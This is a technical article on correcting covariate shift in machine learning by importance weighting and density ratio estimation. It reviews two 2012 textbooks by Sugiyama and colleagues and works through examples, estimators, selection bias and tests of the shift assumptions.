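# Importance weighting and density ratio estimation for covariate shift: the methods of two 2012 textbooks and their limits

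## Covariate shift and the reweighting identity

Covariate shift occurs when the inputs a model is used on are distributed differently from those in its training data, while the relation between inputs and outputs stays the same. For example, a hospital may fit a diagnostic model to its own patients and then give it to a clinic whose patients are older. The standard correction, importance weighting, multiplies the error on each training example by the ratio of its input's probability density in use to its density in training. *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function* (Shimodaira, 2000) gave the problem its usual formulation. Two 2012 textbooks cover the correction at length: *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, by Masashi Sugiyama and Motoaki Kawanabe, and *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning*, by Sugiyama, Taiji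 Suzuki and Takafumi Kanamori.

### Loss, risk and the two distributions

Supervised learning uses pairs of an input x (a chest X-ray, a borrower's history) and an output y (a diagnosis, a repayment) to fit a model f whose prediction f(x) is close to y. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how far the prediction is from y. For numerical outputs, the usual choice is the squared loss, (f(x) − y)². For two-class problems, it is often the 0/1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, so its average is the error rate. The risk of a model is its expected loss over pairs (x, y) drawn from a given distribution, so it depends on that distribution.

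The training distribution p(x,y) produced the labelled examples, and the target distribution q(x,y) is the one on which the model will be used. (Sugiyama and Kawanabe use "test" for the target, many papers use "source" for training, and some authors swap the letters p and q.) Fitting a model by minimising its average loss on the training examples minimises an estimate of the training risk, but the user cares about the target risk.

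If q can differ from p in any way, the training examples provide no usable information about q. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives an extreme case in which the distribution of cat and dog photographs stays the same but every label flips. Someone with only the new photographs could not detect the change. Learning under shift therefore requires assuming that some part of the distribution stays fixed, and the common kinds of shift differ in which part that is.

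### Covariate, label and conditional shift

Under covariate shift, the input distribution changes from p(x) to q(x), but q(y|x) = p(y|x). Amos Storkey gives an example in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (2009), edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues. A model predicts a person's risk of lung cancer in five years from their recent smoking habits. A public smoking ban then changes how much people smoke, but not the risk associated with any given smoking habit.

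Under label shift, the class proportions change, so q(y) differs from p(y), but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same, so q(x|y) = p(x|y). Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, describe a pneumonia classifier trained on a year of chest X-rays in which 0.1% of patients had the disease. By January it flags 5% of patients. Pneumonia looks the same on an X-ray as before, but far more people have it. The weight that corrects for this, q(y)/p(y), depends only on the output. *Learning under Target Shift* (2026) extends this idea to numerical outputs.

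Under conditional shift, the distribution of outputs given inputs changes, so the same input now needs a different output. Dive into Deep Learning calls this "concept shift" and gives the example of soft drink names in the United States. A model that learned the usual word in one region will give the wrong word for the same drink in another. Reweighting the old labels cannot supply the new word, and for drastic cases the textbook recommends collecting new labels and training again.

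These categories overlap, because label shift nearly always changes p(y|x) as well. Lipton and colleagues illustrate this with a model whose only input is whether the patient coughs. Suppose that 80% of pneumonia patients cough and 10% of everyone else does. The probability that a coughing patient has pneumonia is then 0.8% when 0.1% of all patients have it, and about 30% when 5% do. An analyst who mistook this change for covariate shift would see that coughing had become 1.34 times as common and give every coughing patient in the training data a weight of 1.34. The proportion of those patients with pneumonia would stay at 0.8%, so the model would still predict 0.8%.

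Causal direction is a rough guide to whether covariate shift or label shift is the better assumption. Covariate shift suits predicting effects from causes (cancer from smoking), and label shift suits predicting causes from effects (a disease from its symptoms). Lipton and colleagues take this rule from earlier work by Bernhard Schölkopf and others.

### The identity

Write w(x) = q(x)/p(x) for the density ratio, which says how much more common an input is in the target than in training. Write L for the loss L(f(x), y), and E_p and E_q for averages over the training and target distributions. Then

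E_q[L] = ∫ q(x) E_q[L | x] dx = ∫ q(x) E_p[L | x] dx = ∫ p(x) w(x) E_p[L | x] dx = E_p[w(x) L].

The left side is the target risk, and the right side is an average over the training distribution, which can be estimated from training examples. The first step only splits the average into an average over outputs at each input and then over inputs. Replacing E_q[L | x] with E_p[L | x] relies on p(y|x) being unchanged, which gives the model the same expected loss at a given input in both distributions. Replacing q(x) with p(x)w(x) requires overlap, since the ratio w(x) exists only if p(x) is above zero wherever q(x) is.

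Kimura and Hino (2024), in *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning*, give the same derivation in reverse. They trace reweighting to importance sampling, a technique from the early 1950s for estimating an average under one distribution with draws from another. Zhang, Xie and Zhang (2026), in *Handling covariate shift by model averaging*, state that the identity holds for any function of x and y with a finite average, not only losses. They add that if the true density ratio is known, the weighted average loss on the training sample is an unbiased estimate of the target risk for any fixed model.

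Sources differ in how much overlap they assume between the training and target inputs. *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, the first chapter of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book, assumes that the ratio is finite at every input, so the target's range of inputs lies inside the training range. *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi, 2024) makes the stronger assumption that the ratio never exceeds some constant. A ratio can be finite at every input and still have no upper limit. The identity still holds in that case, but estimates from a finite sample may vary greatly from one sample to another.

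Overlap can fail in ordinary applications. Dive into Deep Learning describes a start-up that was developing a blood test for a disease of older men. Blood from healthy older men was hard to get, so the company took its healthy samples from university students. A classifier could separate the two groups almost perfectly by age, hormone levels or diet. But the data included no healthy older men, whom the test would have to clear, and reweighting cannot make up for a group with no samples.

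### A worked example with two types of input

Suppose inputs come in two types, A and B. The training data is 80% A and 20% B, and the target data is 20% A and 80% B. A model's average loss is 0.1 on A and 0.5 on B.

| | Type A | Type B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of training | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Share of target | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Average loss | 0.1 | 0.5 | |
| Weight (target share ÷ training share) | 0.25 | 4 | |
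| Contribution to training risk | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Contribution to target risk | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| Contribution to weighted training risk | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The training risk of 0.18 understates the target risk of 0.42 by more than half, though the model is no worse on either type than before. The weights correct the estimate by making the 80 type A examples in a training set of 100 count as 20, and the 20 type B examples count as 80. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 4 = 1, as it must be whenever overlap holds.

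In the same example, the weighted training risk no longer equals the target risk if an assumption fails. Suppose the right answers for type B change, so that the model's loss on B is 0.9 in the target but still 0.5 in training. The target risk rises to 0.74, but the weighted training risk stays at 0.42 because neither the weights nor the training labels reflect the change. Or suppose the right answers stay the same but the training data contain no B. Type A then has a weight of 0.2, type B has none, and the weighted training risk is 0.02. It omits the other 0.40 of the target risk, which comes from type B.

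### How a shift can change the best model

A shift can also change which model is better. Suppose a second model has a loss of 0.2 on A and 0.3 on B. Its training risk is 0.22, worse than the first model's 0.18, but its target risk is 0.28, better than the first model's 0.42. Someone choosing by unweighted training loss would pick the first model, which has the higher target risk.

The same thing happens when the choice is among infinitely many models, such as all straight lines. In their chapter of the volume by Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues, Kanamori and Shimodaira take outputs that follow the curve y = −x + x³ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.3. Training inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, and target inputs follow one with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.3. For normal inputs with mean m and standard deviation s, the slope of the best-fitting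 line is −1 + 3(m² + s²), which gives +0.5 for training and −0.73 for the target. The curve slopes downward around zero, where the target inputs lie, and rises steeply further right, where many of the training inputs are. On the target distribution, the best line for training has an expected squared error of about 0.29. The best line for the target has an error of about 0.094, of which 0.09 is noise that no model could remove.

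Kanamori and Shimodaira generated 100 training points and fitted a line to them with and without weights. The weighted line was close to an unweighted line they fitted to 100 new points from the target distribution. The two lines are close because the weights nearly remove part of the training data from the fit. A training point at x = 1 has a weight of about 0.01, while the largest weight, near x = −0.28, is about 3.6.

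A straight line is a misspecified model here, meaning that no line matches the true relation between x and y. Fitting a line requires balancing accuracy in one region against accuracy in another, so the best line depends on the input distribution. If a model family contains the true relation, that relation gives the lowest expected loss at every input, and is therefore also best on average under any input distribution. Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, gives the short proof for the negative log-likelihood loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the observed output. If Kanamori and Shimodaira had fitted cubic curves, ordinary and weighted fitting would both have settled on −x + x³ given enough data. They would still have needed the weights to estimate the target risk, which depends on the input distribution even when the best model does not.

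Shimodaira fitted statistical models by maximising a weighted log-likelihood and asked which weights give the best predictions in the population of interest. If the model is correctly specified, equal weights are best. If it is misspecified, the best weights are the density ratio when the sample is large, and something between the density ratio and equal weights when the sample is of moderate size. Survey statisticians already used a version of this method, weighting respondents to make up for unequal chances of selection.

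Storkey objects that importance weighting has little to do with shift as such. If p(y|x) has not changed, the right prediction for any given input has not changed either. A person's cancer risk, for example, does not depend on how much strangers smoke. In his view, the weights let an analyst fit a simple model to the part of the curve that matters instead of building a richer model of the whole. He calls this "a computational benefit rather than a fundamental modeling benefit". His logic is sound, but it helps only an analyst who can specify the richer model and has the data to fit it. Sugiyama and Kawanabe reply in effect, in *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, that practical models are always misspecified to some degree, because nobody knows enough in advance to get the form exactly right. They also concede that a hopelessly wrong model, such as a straight line through a wildly oscillating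 curve, gives meaningless predictions with or without weights. The method is therefore best suited to models that are approximately correct. It is harder to say how much it helps a very flexible model, such as a large neural network.

### The data required

Importance weighting uses labelled examples (x, y) from the training distribution and inputs alone from the target distribution. Its main practical advantage is that it doesn't need target outputs. A clinic, for example, has its new patients' X-rays long before it has confirmed diagnoses. But without target outputs, the two samples contain no direct evidence on whether p(y|x) has stayed the same, so the analyst has to assume that it has.

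The target inputs serve only to estimate w(x). In the two-type example, counting is enough. If 800 of 1,000 target inputs and 200 of 1,000 training inputs are of type B, the estimated weight for B is 4. With X-rays or text, almost every input occurs only once, so counting can't give useful estimates of the weights.

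## What the two books contain and how they teach

Both 2012 textbooks address the case where the density ratio can't be estimated by counting. In *Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Sugiyama and Kawanabe use the ratio only to correct for a shift in the inputs. In *Density Ratio Estimation in Machine Learning*, Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori study the ratio itself and treat correcting for shift as one of its uses. The basic advice in both books is to estimate the ratio directly instead of estimating two densities and dividing.

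### The principle of avoiding density estimation

Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues (2009), in *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing*, argue against the obvious way to find w(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is to estimate q(x) from the target inputs and p(x) from the training inputs, then divide. They cite "Vapnik's principle", named after the statistician Vladimir Vapnik, that analysts should avoid density estimation where possible because it is often harder than the task it is meant to serve. Their example is the support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary between two classes without describing how the inputs in each class are distributed.

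The same reasoning applies to the ratio, which can be computed from the two densities but is not enough to recover them. For example, if the ratio is 1 at every input, p and q are identical, but their shape is still unknown. Tian describes a case with many independent features, only one of which changes its distribution. The others cancel in the division, so the ratio depends on one feature, while each density depends on all of them.

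Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori point out in *Density Ratio Estimation* that division can also magnify errors. Suppose that at some input q is 0.04 and p is 0.01, so the weight q/p should be 4. If the analyst estimates p as 0.005, the weight doubles to 8. The same error where p is 0.5 would change the weight by only about 1%. The worst errors therefore tend to fall on inputs that are rare in training, and these often have the largest weights.

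Vapnik's principle is a rule of thumb with exceptions. An analyst who knows that a single input feature follows a normal distribution in both samples needs to estimate only two means and two standard deviations to calculate the ratio. The ratio can also vary more widely than either density. If training inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and target inputs are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, the ratio is 0.5 exp(3x²/8), which is 0.5 at x = 0, about 15 at x = 3 and about 200 at x = 4.

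The case for direct estimation is therefore partly experimental. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues report that direct methods were more accurate than the two-step approach in extensive experiments. Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2011) also write in *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* that the two-step approach performs poorly in practice. But these researchers developed several of the direct methods themselves, so the comparisons are not independent.

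### The MIT Press book: from weighted training to applications

Sugiyama and Kawanabe begin with a toy example and leave the formal definitions until later. In *Introduction and Problem Formulation*, they plot training points on the left of a graph and target points on the right. A straight line fitted by ordinary least squares follows the training points and misses the target points. With importance weighting, training points to the left of about x = 1.2 have almost no weight, so the line follows the rest and passes close to the target points.

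The example is easy to follow, but it could mislead a beginner. The target points lie outside the region of the training points, and the authors call the task extrapolation. The training density on the right must be small but above zero for overlap to hold. The line predicts well there because the curve happens to stay nearly straight beyond the last training points, but the weights provide no evidence that it will.

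After the introduction, the book explains what the weights are for before it explains how to estimate them. Chapter 2 adds weights to methods that many readers already know, including least squares, logistic regression, support vector machines and boosting. Chapter 3 covers model selection. Standard criteria such as cross-validation are no longer guaranteed to be unbiased when the input distribution shifts, and weighting restores that guarantee. Both chapters assume the weights are known. Chapter 4 presents six ways to estimate them, from kernel density estimation to uLSIF, and compares them in experiments.

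Chapter 5 deals with inputs that have many features. As in Tian's example, the two distributions may differ in only a few directions, so the chapter's methods search for those directions and estimate the ratio there. Chapter 6 compares covariate shift with sample selection bias, which arises when the process that picks the sample favours some cases over others. James Heckman received the Nobel Prize in economics in 2000 for his work on correcting this bias. Chapter 7 covers applications, including brain–computer interfaces, speaker identification and robot control.

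### Active learning as a shift the learner causes

The next three chapters cover active learning, in which the learner chooses which inputs to have labeled. This is useful when labels are expensive. It also causes covariate shift, because the learner's choices give the training inputs a different distribution from the target inputs, which come from the environment. Sugiyama and Kawanabe call the shift inevitable in this setting.

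A shift that the learner causes by choosing which inputs to label is easier to correct than one from outside, because the learner can know the weights. Suppose a clinic has 1,000 unlabelled X-rays that represent its patients well, 900 ordinary-looking and 100 unusual, and can pay a radiologist to label 100 of them. It thinks the unusual images are more informative, so it picks 50 at random from each group. Ordinary images make up 90% of the target but 50% of the training set, so each has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each unusual image has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The clinic does not have to estimate any density or ratio. It also has good reason to believe that p(y|x) is the same in both distributions, because it chose the images by appearance alone and the same radiologist would have labelled the rest the same way.

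This depends on random selection that gives every image some chance of being chosen. If the clinic sent the radiologist only the images with the most uncertain predictions from its current model, the other images would have no chance of selection, and overlap would fail.

Active learning also complicates model selection, because the model must be fixed before the best inputs to label can be chosen, and the training inputs must be fixed before the best model can be chosen. Sugiyama and Kawanabe call this a chicken-and-egg problem and devote chapter 9 to compromises. They favour an ensemble approach over choosing sequentially or choosing everything in one batch, both of which show limitations in their numerical examples. Chapter 10 applies active learning to robot exploration and semiconductor wafer alignment.

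### The Cambridge book: the ratio as a general tool

Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori (2012) begin their *Preface* with Vapnik's principle. Designing a direct method like the support vector machine for every task would take a lot of work, so they propose density ratio estimation as a step that many tasks can share. In the book's *Foreword* (2012), the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich goes further and writes that "virtually all problems in machine learning" can be posed as estimating density ratios. That doesn't make estimating a ratio the best way to solve them. A support vector machine already classifies without estimating any density, so estimating a ratio first would need some other justification.

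Part II of the book presents five families of estimator:

- density estimation, which estimates both densities and divides
- moment matching, which chooses weights that make averages over the training inputs agree with averages over the target inputs
- probabilistic classification, which trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart
- density fitting, which multiplies p(x) by a model of the ratio and fits the product to q(x)
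- density-ratio fitting, which fits the model to the ratio itself.

*Unified Framework* (Sugiyama, Suzuki and Kanamori, 2012) brings several of these methods together by fitting a model r(x) to the true ratio w(x). The fit minimises a Bregman divergence, a type of discrepancy measure that includes squared error. Different choices of divergence lead to KMM, logistic regression, KLIEP and least-squares fitting. The task resembles ordinary regression, except that the analyst has no observations of the true ratio, not even noisy ones. With squared error, the reweighting identity makes the fit possible without them. The part of the error that depends on the model involves the unknown ratio only through the average of r(x)w(x) over training inputs. That equals the average of r(x) over target inputs, which can be estimated from a sample.

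Part III applies the estimators. *Importance Sampling* (2012), the chapter on reweighting, takes up 21 of the book's 329 pages. The other chapters form different ratios from different pairs of distributions:

| Task | Ratio | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting covariate shift | Target inputs to training inputs | The weight of a training example |
| Outlier detection | Clean reference data to the data under inspection | A small value suggests an outlier |
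| Two-sample test | One sample's density to the other's | Departures from 1 are evidence that the distributions differ |
| Mutual information | p(x,y) to p(x)p(y) | The average of its logarithm under p(x,y) measures how strongly x and y depend on each other |
| Conditional density | p(x,y) to p(x) | The ratio is p(y\|x) itself |

Part IV is theoretical. Two of its chapters analyse how estimates of the ratio converge, one for models with a fixed number of parameters and one for non-parametric models. The others cover a two-sample test and numerical stability. In his Japanese reading guide, *確率密度比に基づく機械学習* ("Machine Learning Based on Density Ratio"), Yamada calls the book the bible of the field and says it covers nearly all results up to 2011. He describes Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book as a specialist text on covariate shift.

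### What each book asks of its reader

Neither book is for complete beginners, and booksellers list both as professional and scholarly works. A reader who knows basic probability, linear algebra and least squares can follow the opening of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book. The estimators require more background, because KLIEP uses constrained optimisation and the theory of KMM uses reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces, which are spaces of functions built from a measure of similarity between inputs. The convergence chapters of the Cambridge book also assume some knowledge of statistical theory.

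The chapters of the two books teach in similar ways. Dietterich describes the Cambridge book as repeatedly defining a problem, reviewing earlier work, deriving a method and testing it numerically. Most of the method chapters in Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book also contain numerical examples. The books differ more in how they organise real applications. Sugiyama and Kawanabe devote whole chapters to particular engineering problems, while the Cambridge book groups its applications by statistical task.

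Readers of both books could run the methods before mastering the derivations. Dietterich notes that the authors' web pages offered implementations of most of the Cambridge book's methods. Sugiyama, Kanamori and colleagues list MATLAB programs for KLIEP and uLSIF, and R programs for the two least-squares methods.

A reader of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book should be able to estimate weights from labelled training data and unlabelled target inputs, then use them to train and select a model. A reader of the Cambridge book should be able to recognise a density ratio in an unfamiliar problem and choose an estimator for it. That book is less suitable as a first guide to covariate shift because the estimators come before the chapter on reweighting.

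### How later courses present the material

By 2023 Sugiyama was teaching the method of the 2012 books as background. In his workshop slides, *Transfer Learning* (Sugiyama, 2023), he covers weighted training and direct estimation briefly under the heading "basics", and names only KMM and least-squares fitting as estimators. He labels the sequence of estimating weights and then training with them "classics", and criticises it because the training step ignores errors in the weights. This objection resembles Vapnik's principle, since an accurate ratio is only a step towards an accurate predictor. As an alternative, he describes minimising an upper bound on the target risk over the weights and the predictor together, and reports that this one-step method did better in experiments. He then moves on to distributions that keep changing after training, which require repeated updates.

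Tian, who prepared a one-day course with Yang Feng in 2024, first asks whether weights are necessary. A correctly specified model does not require them, though a shift can still make its predictions less accurate. If y = θx plus noise with variance σ², and θ is estimated by ordinary least squares from n training examples, the extra squared error on the target is about σ²/n times the ratio of the average x² in the target to the average x² in training. If that ratio is 10, the analyst needs about ten times as many examples for the same accuracy as without a shift, but no weights. Tian cites a theorem by Ge and colleagues that extends this result to maximum likelihood with many parameters. Sugiyama and Kawanabe assume that practical models are always somewhat wrong, so they start with weighting. Tian's order is more useful to someone deciding whether to use the method, because it shows the unweighted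 performance that weighting has to improve on.

Tian then gives a bound for models trained with estimated weights. If the loss never exceeds a constant C, the target risk is at most the sum of three terms: the lowest target risk in the model family, a sampling error that shrinks as the training set grows, and 2C times the average absolute error of the weights. The bound lets readers judge an estimator by its effect on predictions. The theory for KLIEP instead bounds the Hellinger distance, which is the root mean squared difference between the square roots of the estimated and true weights. Tian suggests that this guarantee may be too weak, but if both sets of weights average 1 over the training distribution, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the average absolute error to twice the Hellinger distance. The KLIEP result therefore also bounds the average absolute error, up to sampling error.

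### Two reading orders

A student interested in theory could start with Shimodaira's 2000 paper and the opening of Tian's lecture, which explain when weights matter. *Density Ratio Estimation*, the open review by the Cambridge authors, then derives the main estimators in one notation, and *Density-ratio matching under the Bregman divergence* presents the unified framework. The student could then read Parts II and IV of the Cambridge book. *Learning density ratios in causal inference using Bregman–Riesz regression* (2025) extends this work to causal questions, where the numerator of the ratio usually describes an intervention nobody has observed.

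A student who wants to apply the method should begin with chapters 1 and 2 of Sugiyama and Kawanabe's book, then read chapter 4 before section 3.3, on importance-weighted cross-validation. The book puts section 3.3 first, but in practice the weights must be estimated before they can be used in cross-validation. *A Density-ratio Framework for Statistical Data Processing* is an open alternative to chapter 4 and includes pseudocode. Its notation needs care, because q(x) is the training density and q′(x) is the target density. *Covariate shift adjustment*, an exercise for the R package densityratio, provides practice, and Kimura and Hino cover more recent applications.

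Neither book's table of contents lists a chapter on deciding whether p(y|x) has stayed the same, a question an applied student has to face before estimating any weights. Sugiyama (2024), in *Importance-Weighting Approach to Distribution Shift Adaptation*, acknowledges that identifying the type of shift is "challenging".

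## Checking the assumptions before reweighting

Importance weighting estimates the target risk correctly only under three conditions, which an analyst should check before estimating any weights:

- The shift is in the inputs alone, so p(y|x) is the same in training and target.
- The training data cover the target, so any input that can occur in use can also occur in training.
- The target inputs that the analyst has collected are a representative sample of the inputs the model will receive.

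### Why inputs alone cannot reveal a change in p(y|x)

The labelled training examples come from p(x,y) and the unlabelled target inputs come from q(x). Neither distribution involves q(y|x), so any given dataset is equally probable whether q(y|x) equals p(y|x) or is its exact opposite. The result of a statistical test depends only on the dataset, so a test of whether q(y|x) equals p(y|x) must reject equality equally often in both cases. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect a complete reversal of the labels 5% of the time, however large the samples.

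The analyst therefore needs either some target labels or knowledge of how the data arose. The clinic that chose X-rays for labelling by their appearance knew how its data arose because it controlled the selection. With data from outside sources, the analyst usually needs a causal argument. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) consider a hidden variable whose distribution differs between two places. If it affects only the inputs, which then affect the output, the result is covariate shift. If it affects only the output, which then affects the inputs, the result is label shift. If it affects both directly, which Reddy and colleagues consider the usual case, p(x), p(y), p(y|x) and p(x|y) can all change at once.

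Whether p(y|x) changes also depends on which features the dataset contains. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients under 60 and 10% of older patients, in both the training and target populations. Older patients make up half of the training population and 90% of the target. If the records include age, p(y|x) is the same in both populations and weighting by age works. If the records omit age, and the other features carry no information about it, the disease rate for the same recorded features is 5.5% in training and 9.1% in the target, so the covariate shift has become a conditional shift. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives the general rule that even if p(y|x) is stable, the distribution of y given some summary of x may change unless x can be recovered from the summary.

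### Selection that depends on the outcome

Sample selection bias is covariate shift if the chance of selection depends only on x, because selection then leaves p(y|x) unchanged. The covariate shift assumption fails if people with the same x but different outcomes have different chances of selection.

For example, suppose a bank wants to predict default among all loan applicants but has repayment records only for those it approved. At every income level, 20% of applicants would default. A loan officer who interviews them approves 90% of those who would repay and 40% of those who would default. The bank approves 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 80% of applicants at each income level, and 10% of the approved applicants default. Since the approval rate is the same at every level, approved applicants have the same distribution of incomes as all applicants. Every weight is therefore 1, and a comparison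 of the inputs shows no shift. But a model trained on the bank's records to predict default from income would estimate the risk at 10%, half the true rate among all applicants.

Heckman's model describes this kind of selection with two equations. The outcome is y = βx + ε, and a case enters the sample if γz + u is above zero, where z contains the features that affect selection. The errors ε and u are normal with correlation ρ, u has a standard deviation of 1, and ε has a standard deviation of σ. Among the selected cases, the average outcome is

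βx + ρσ φ(γz)/Φ(γz),

where φ is the standard normal density and Φ is its cumulative probability. If ρ is zero, the second term vanishes. Otherwise the selected cases have a different average outcome from the whole population at the same x. Weights that depend only on x cannot remove the difference, because they leave the distribution of outcomes at each x as it was.

Heckman's correction estimates γ from records of who entered the sample, then adds the ratio φ(γz)/Φ(γz) to the regression as an extra feature. It requires the features of the unselected cases, but not their outcomes. It also assumes the errors are normal and, in practice, needs a feature that affects selection but not the outcome. If the bank assigned applicants to loan officers at random, each officer's strictness could be that feature.

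### How often conditional shift occurs

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how much of the accuracy lost under real shifts came from changes in p(y|x). They used five tabular datasets: three from the US census (on income, public health insurance and moving house), one on US traffic accidents and one on taxi journeys. Most shifts were between places, such as two states or cities, and some were between years. The study covered 169 training–target pairs in seven settings, with 22 algorithms and more than 86,000 model configurations.

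Liu and colleagues had labels for both datasets in each pair, so they could divide the drop in accuracy into parts. Namkoong explains the method in *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*. The analyst first trains a classifier to separate training inputs from target inputs, then uses its probabilities to reweight both samples to a shared distribution. This distribution is proportional to p(x)q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), which is high only where the training density p(x) and the target density q(x) are both high. The analyst then calculates the model's average loss on the training data, on the shared distribution with training labels, on the shared distribution with target labels, and on the target data. The difference between the two averages on the shared distribution measures conditional shift, because the inputs have the same distribution in both.

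In the earlier example, suppose again that the model's loss on inputs of type B rises from 0.5 in training to 0.9 in the target. If the shared distribution is half A and half B, the four averages are 0.18, 0.30, 0.50 and 0.74. Conditional shift accounts for the rise from 0.30 to 0.50, which is 36% of the total rise of 0.56. This share depends partly on the choice of shared distribution. It would be 14% with the training mix of inputs and 57% with the target mix.

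The results for seven illustrative pairs varied widely:

| Prediction task | Training → target | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Share due to conditional shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi journeys | New York → Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Income | California → Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Moving house | Mississippi → Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska → Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
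| Traffic accidents | California → Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010 → 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |
| Income | Mostly younger → mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last pair artificially, by sampling Californians of different ages, because the natural shifts contained so little pure covariate shift.

The paper's introduction attributes the loss mainly to conditional shift in 80% of the 169 pairs, while its results section reports that conditional shift caused over half the loss in 87.2% of them. The paper also describes the 169 both as all the pairs in the seven settings and as the pairs that lost more than 8 points of accuracy, but one of the pairs in the table lost only 6.4 points. By either figure, conditional shift is the main problem in these datasets. However, much of the evidence comes from one country's census, and many pairs share a training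 state, so the 169 pairs are not independent cases.

Liu and colleagues found a different pattern when they trained models on the largest demographic group in established tabular benchmarks, such as white men, and tested them on the smallest, such as non-white women. These models did nearly as well on the smaller group as models fitted to it, which suggests that p(y|x) was similar in both groups.

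In *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, revised 2025), the same team extended the study to eight datasets and 172 pairs, and again found that conditional shift was the most common kind. *Explaining Concept Shift with Interpretable Feature Attribution* (2025) identified 87 cases of conditional shift in income data from different US states. On another real dataset, adjusting how the model used six features recovered all the lost performance, while correcting for covariate or label shift helped little.

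Liu and colleagues suggest that missing features explain the pattern. A census record omits much of what determines a person's income, such as local economic conditions. For example, the relation between income and occupation differs between Puerto Rico and California partly because their main languages differ. They expect images and text to be more stable, because a photograph or passage usually contains most of what a person needs to label it. They offer no measurements, but this is plausible for tasks such as naming the animal in a photograph, and less so when the right label depends on something outside the input. Whether a comment is offensive can depend on where and to whom someone made it, and the answers to many chatbot questions change with the date.

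### Testing with some target labels

An analyst who can label a small random sample of target inputs can compare the model's average loss on that sample with the weighted estimate from the training data. In the earlier example where the loss on type B rises to 0.9, the two values differ by 0.32. With 0/1 loss, an average over 50 labelled inputs has a standard error of about 0.07, so a gap of 0.32 would be obvious. A gap of 0.1 would be only about two standard errors even with 100 labels.

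Averages can also agree by chance, for example if the model gets worse on some inputs and better on others. *Weighted conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) describes a test that compares whole distributions of a score, such as the absolute prediction error. If p(y|x) is stable and the weights are correct, the weighted scores from the original distribution should have the same distribution as the unweighted scores from the target. The test uses the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. A rejection means that at least one of these assumptions is false, but it doesn't identify which. Failure to reject doesn't confirm either assumption, because different errors can produce the same scores. If a model's predictions were always 1 too high on the original distribution and always 1 too low on the target, the absolute errors would be identical.

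*Testing Homogeneity of Conditional Distributions* (2026) points out that an ordinary two-sample test on pairs (x, y) can reject simply because the inputs differ, which covariate shift allows. A test of the covariate shift assumption therefore has to adjust for the inputs first.

Bordino and Berrett (2025), in *Density Ratio Permutation Tests with connections to distributional shifts and conditional two-sample testing*, make this adjustment through the density ratio. Their test pools the two samples and repeatedly reassigns the items to training and target places. It makes the probability of each reassignment proportional to the product of the hypothesised ratios of the items in target places, whereas an ordinary permutation test makes every reassignment equally likely. For example, with one item of type A (ratio 0.25), one of type B (ratio 4) and a single target place, the B item goes to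 that place with probability 4/4.25, or 94%. If the hypothesised ratio is correct, the real data should look like a typical reassignment.

With inputs alone, this procedure tests whether a proposed set of weights is correct. With labels from both samples, it tests the covariate shift assumption, q(x,y) = w(x)p(x,y). It controls the false alarm rate exactly if the analyst fixes the ratio in advance. If the analyst estimates the ratio from part of the data, errors in the estimate can raise the false alarm rate, and Bordino and Berrett bound the increase.

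Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report in *Testing Conditional Distribution Equality Using Generative Models* that existing tests of this kind often lose power when there are many features. Their alternative trains a generative model to produce synthetic outputs for given inputs, then compares these with the observed outputs. It had strong power in their high-dimensional experiments, but it relies on learning the conditional distribution accurately.

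Target labels can also help adapt the model. In *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts*, Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024) studied 7,650 shifts between US states. They converted each census record to text, encoded it with a language model and trained a small neural network on the embeddings. For the health insurance task, further training on 32 labelled target examples improved performance by an average of 1.2 percentage points over all 2,550 state pairs, and 5.4 points over the worst 500. An analyst with only a few dozen labels may therefore gain more by using them to adapt the model than by testing an assumption that is probably false.

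### Three versions of overlap

Between the two versions of overlap described earlier, support coverage (a finite ratio at every input) and a ratio that never exceeds some constant M, lies a third. It requires the ratio to have finite moments, which usually means that the average of w(x)² over training inputs is finite. Normal distributions can satisfy any of these:

| Training inputs | Target inputs | Ratio | Overlap |
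|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 2 | Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | 2 exp(−3x²/8) | Bounded: the ratio never exceeds 2 |
| Normal, mean 0, s.d. 1 | Normal, mean 1, s.d. 1 | exp(x − 1/2) | Unbounded, but the average squared ratio is about 2.7 |
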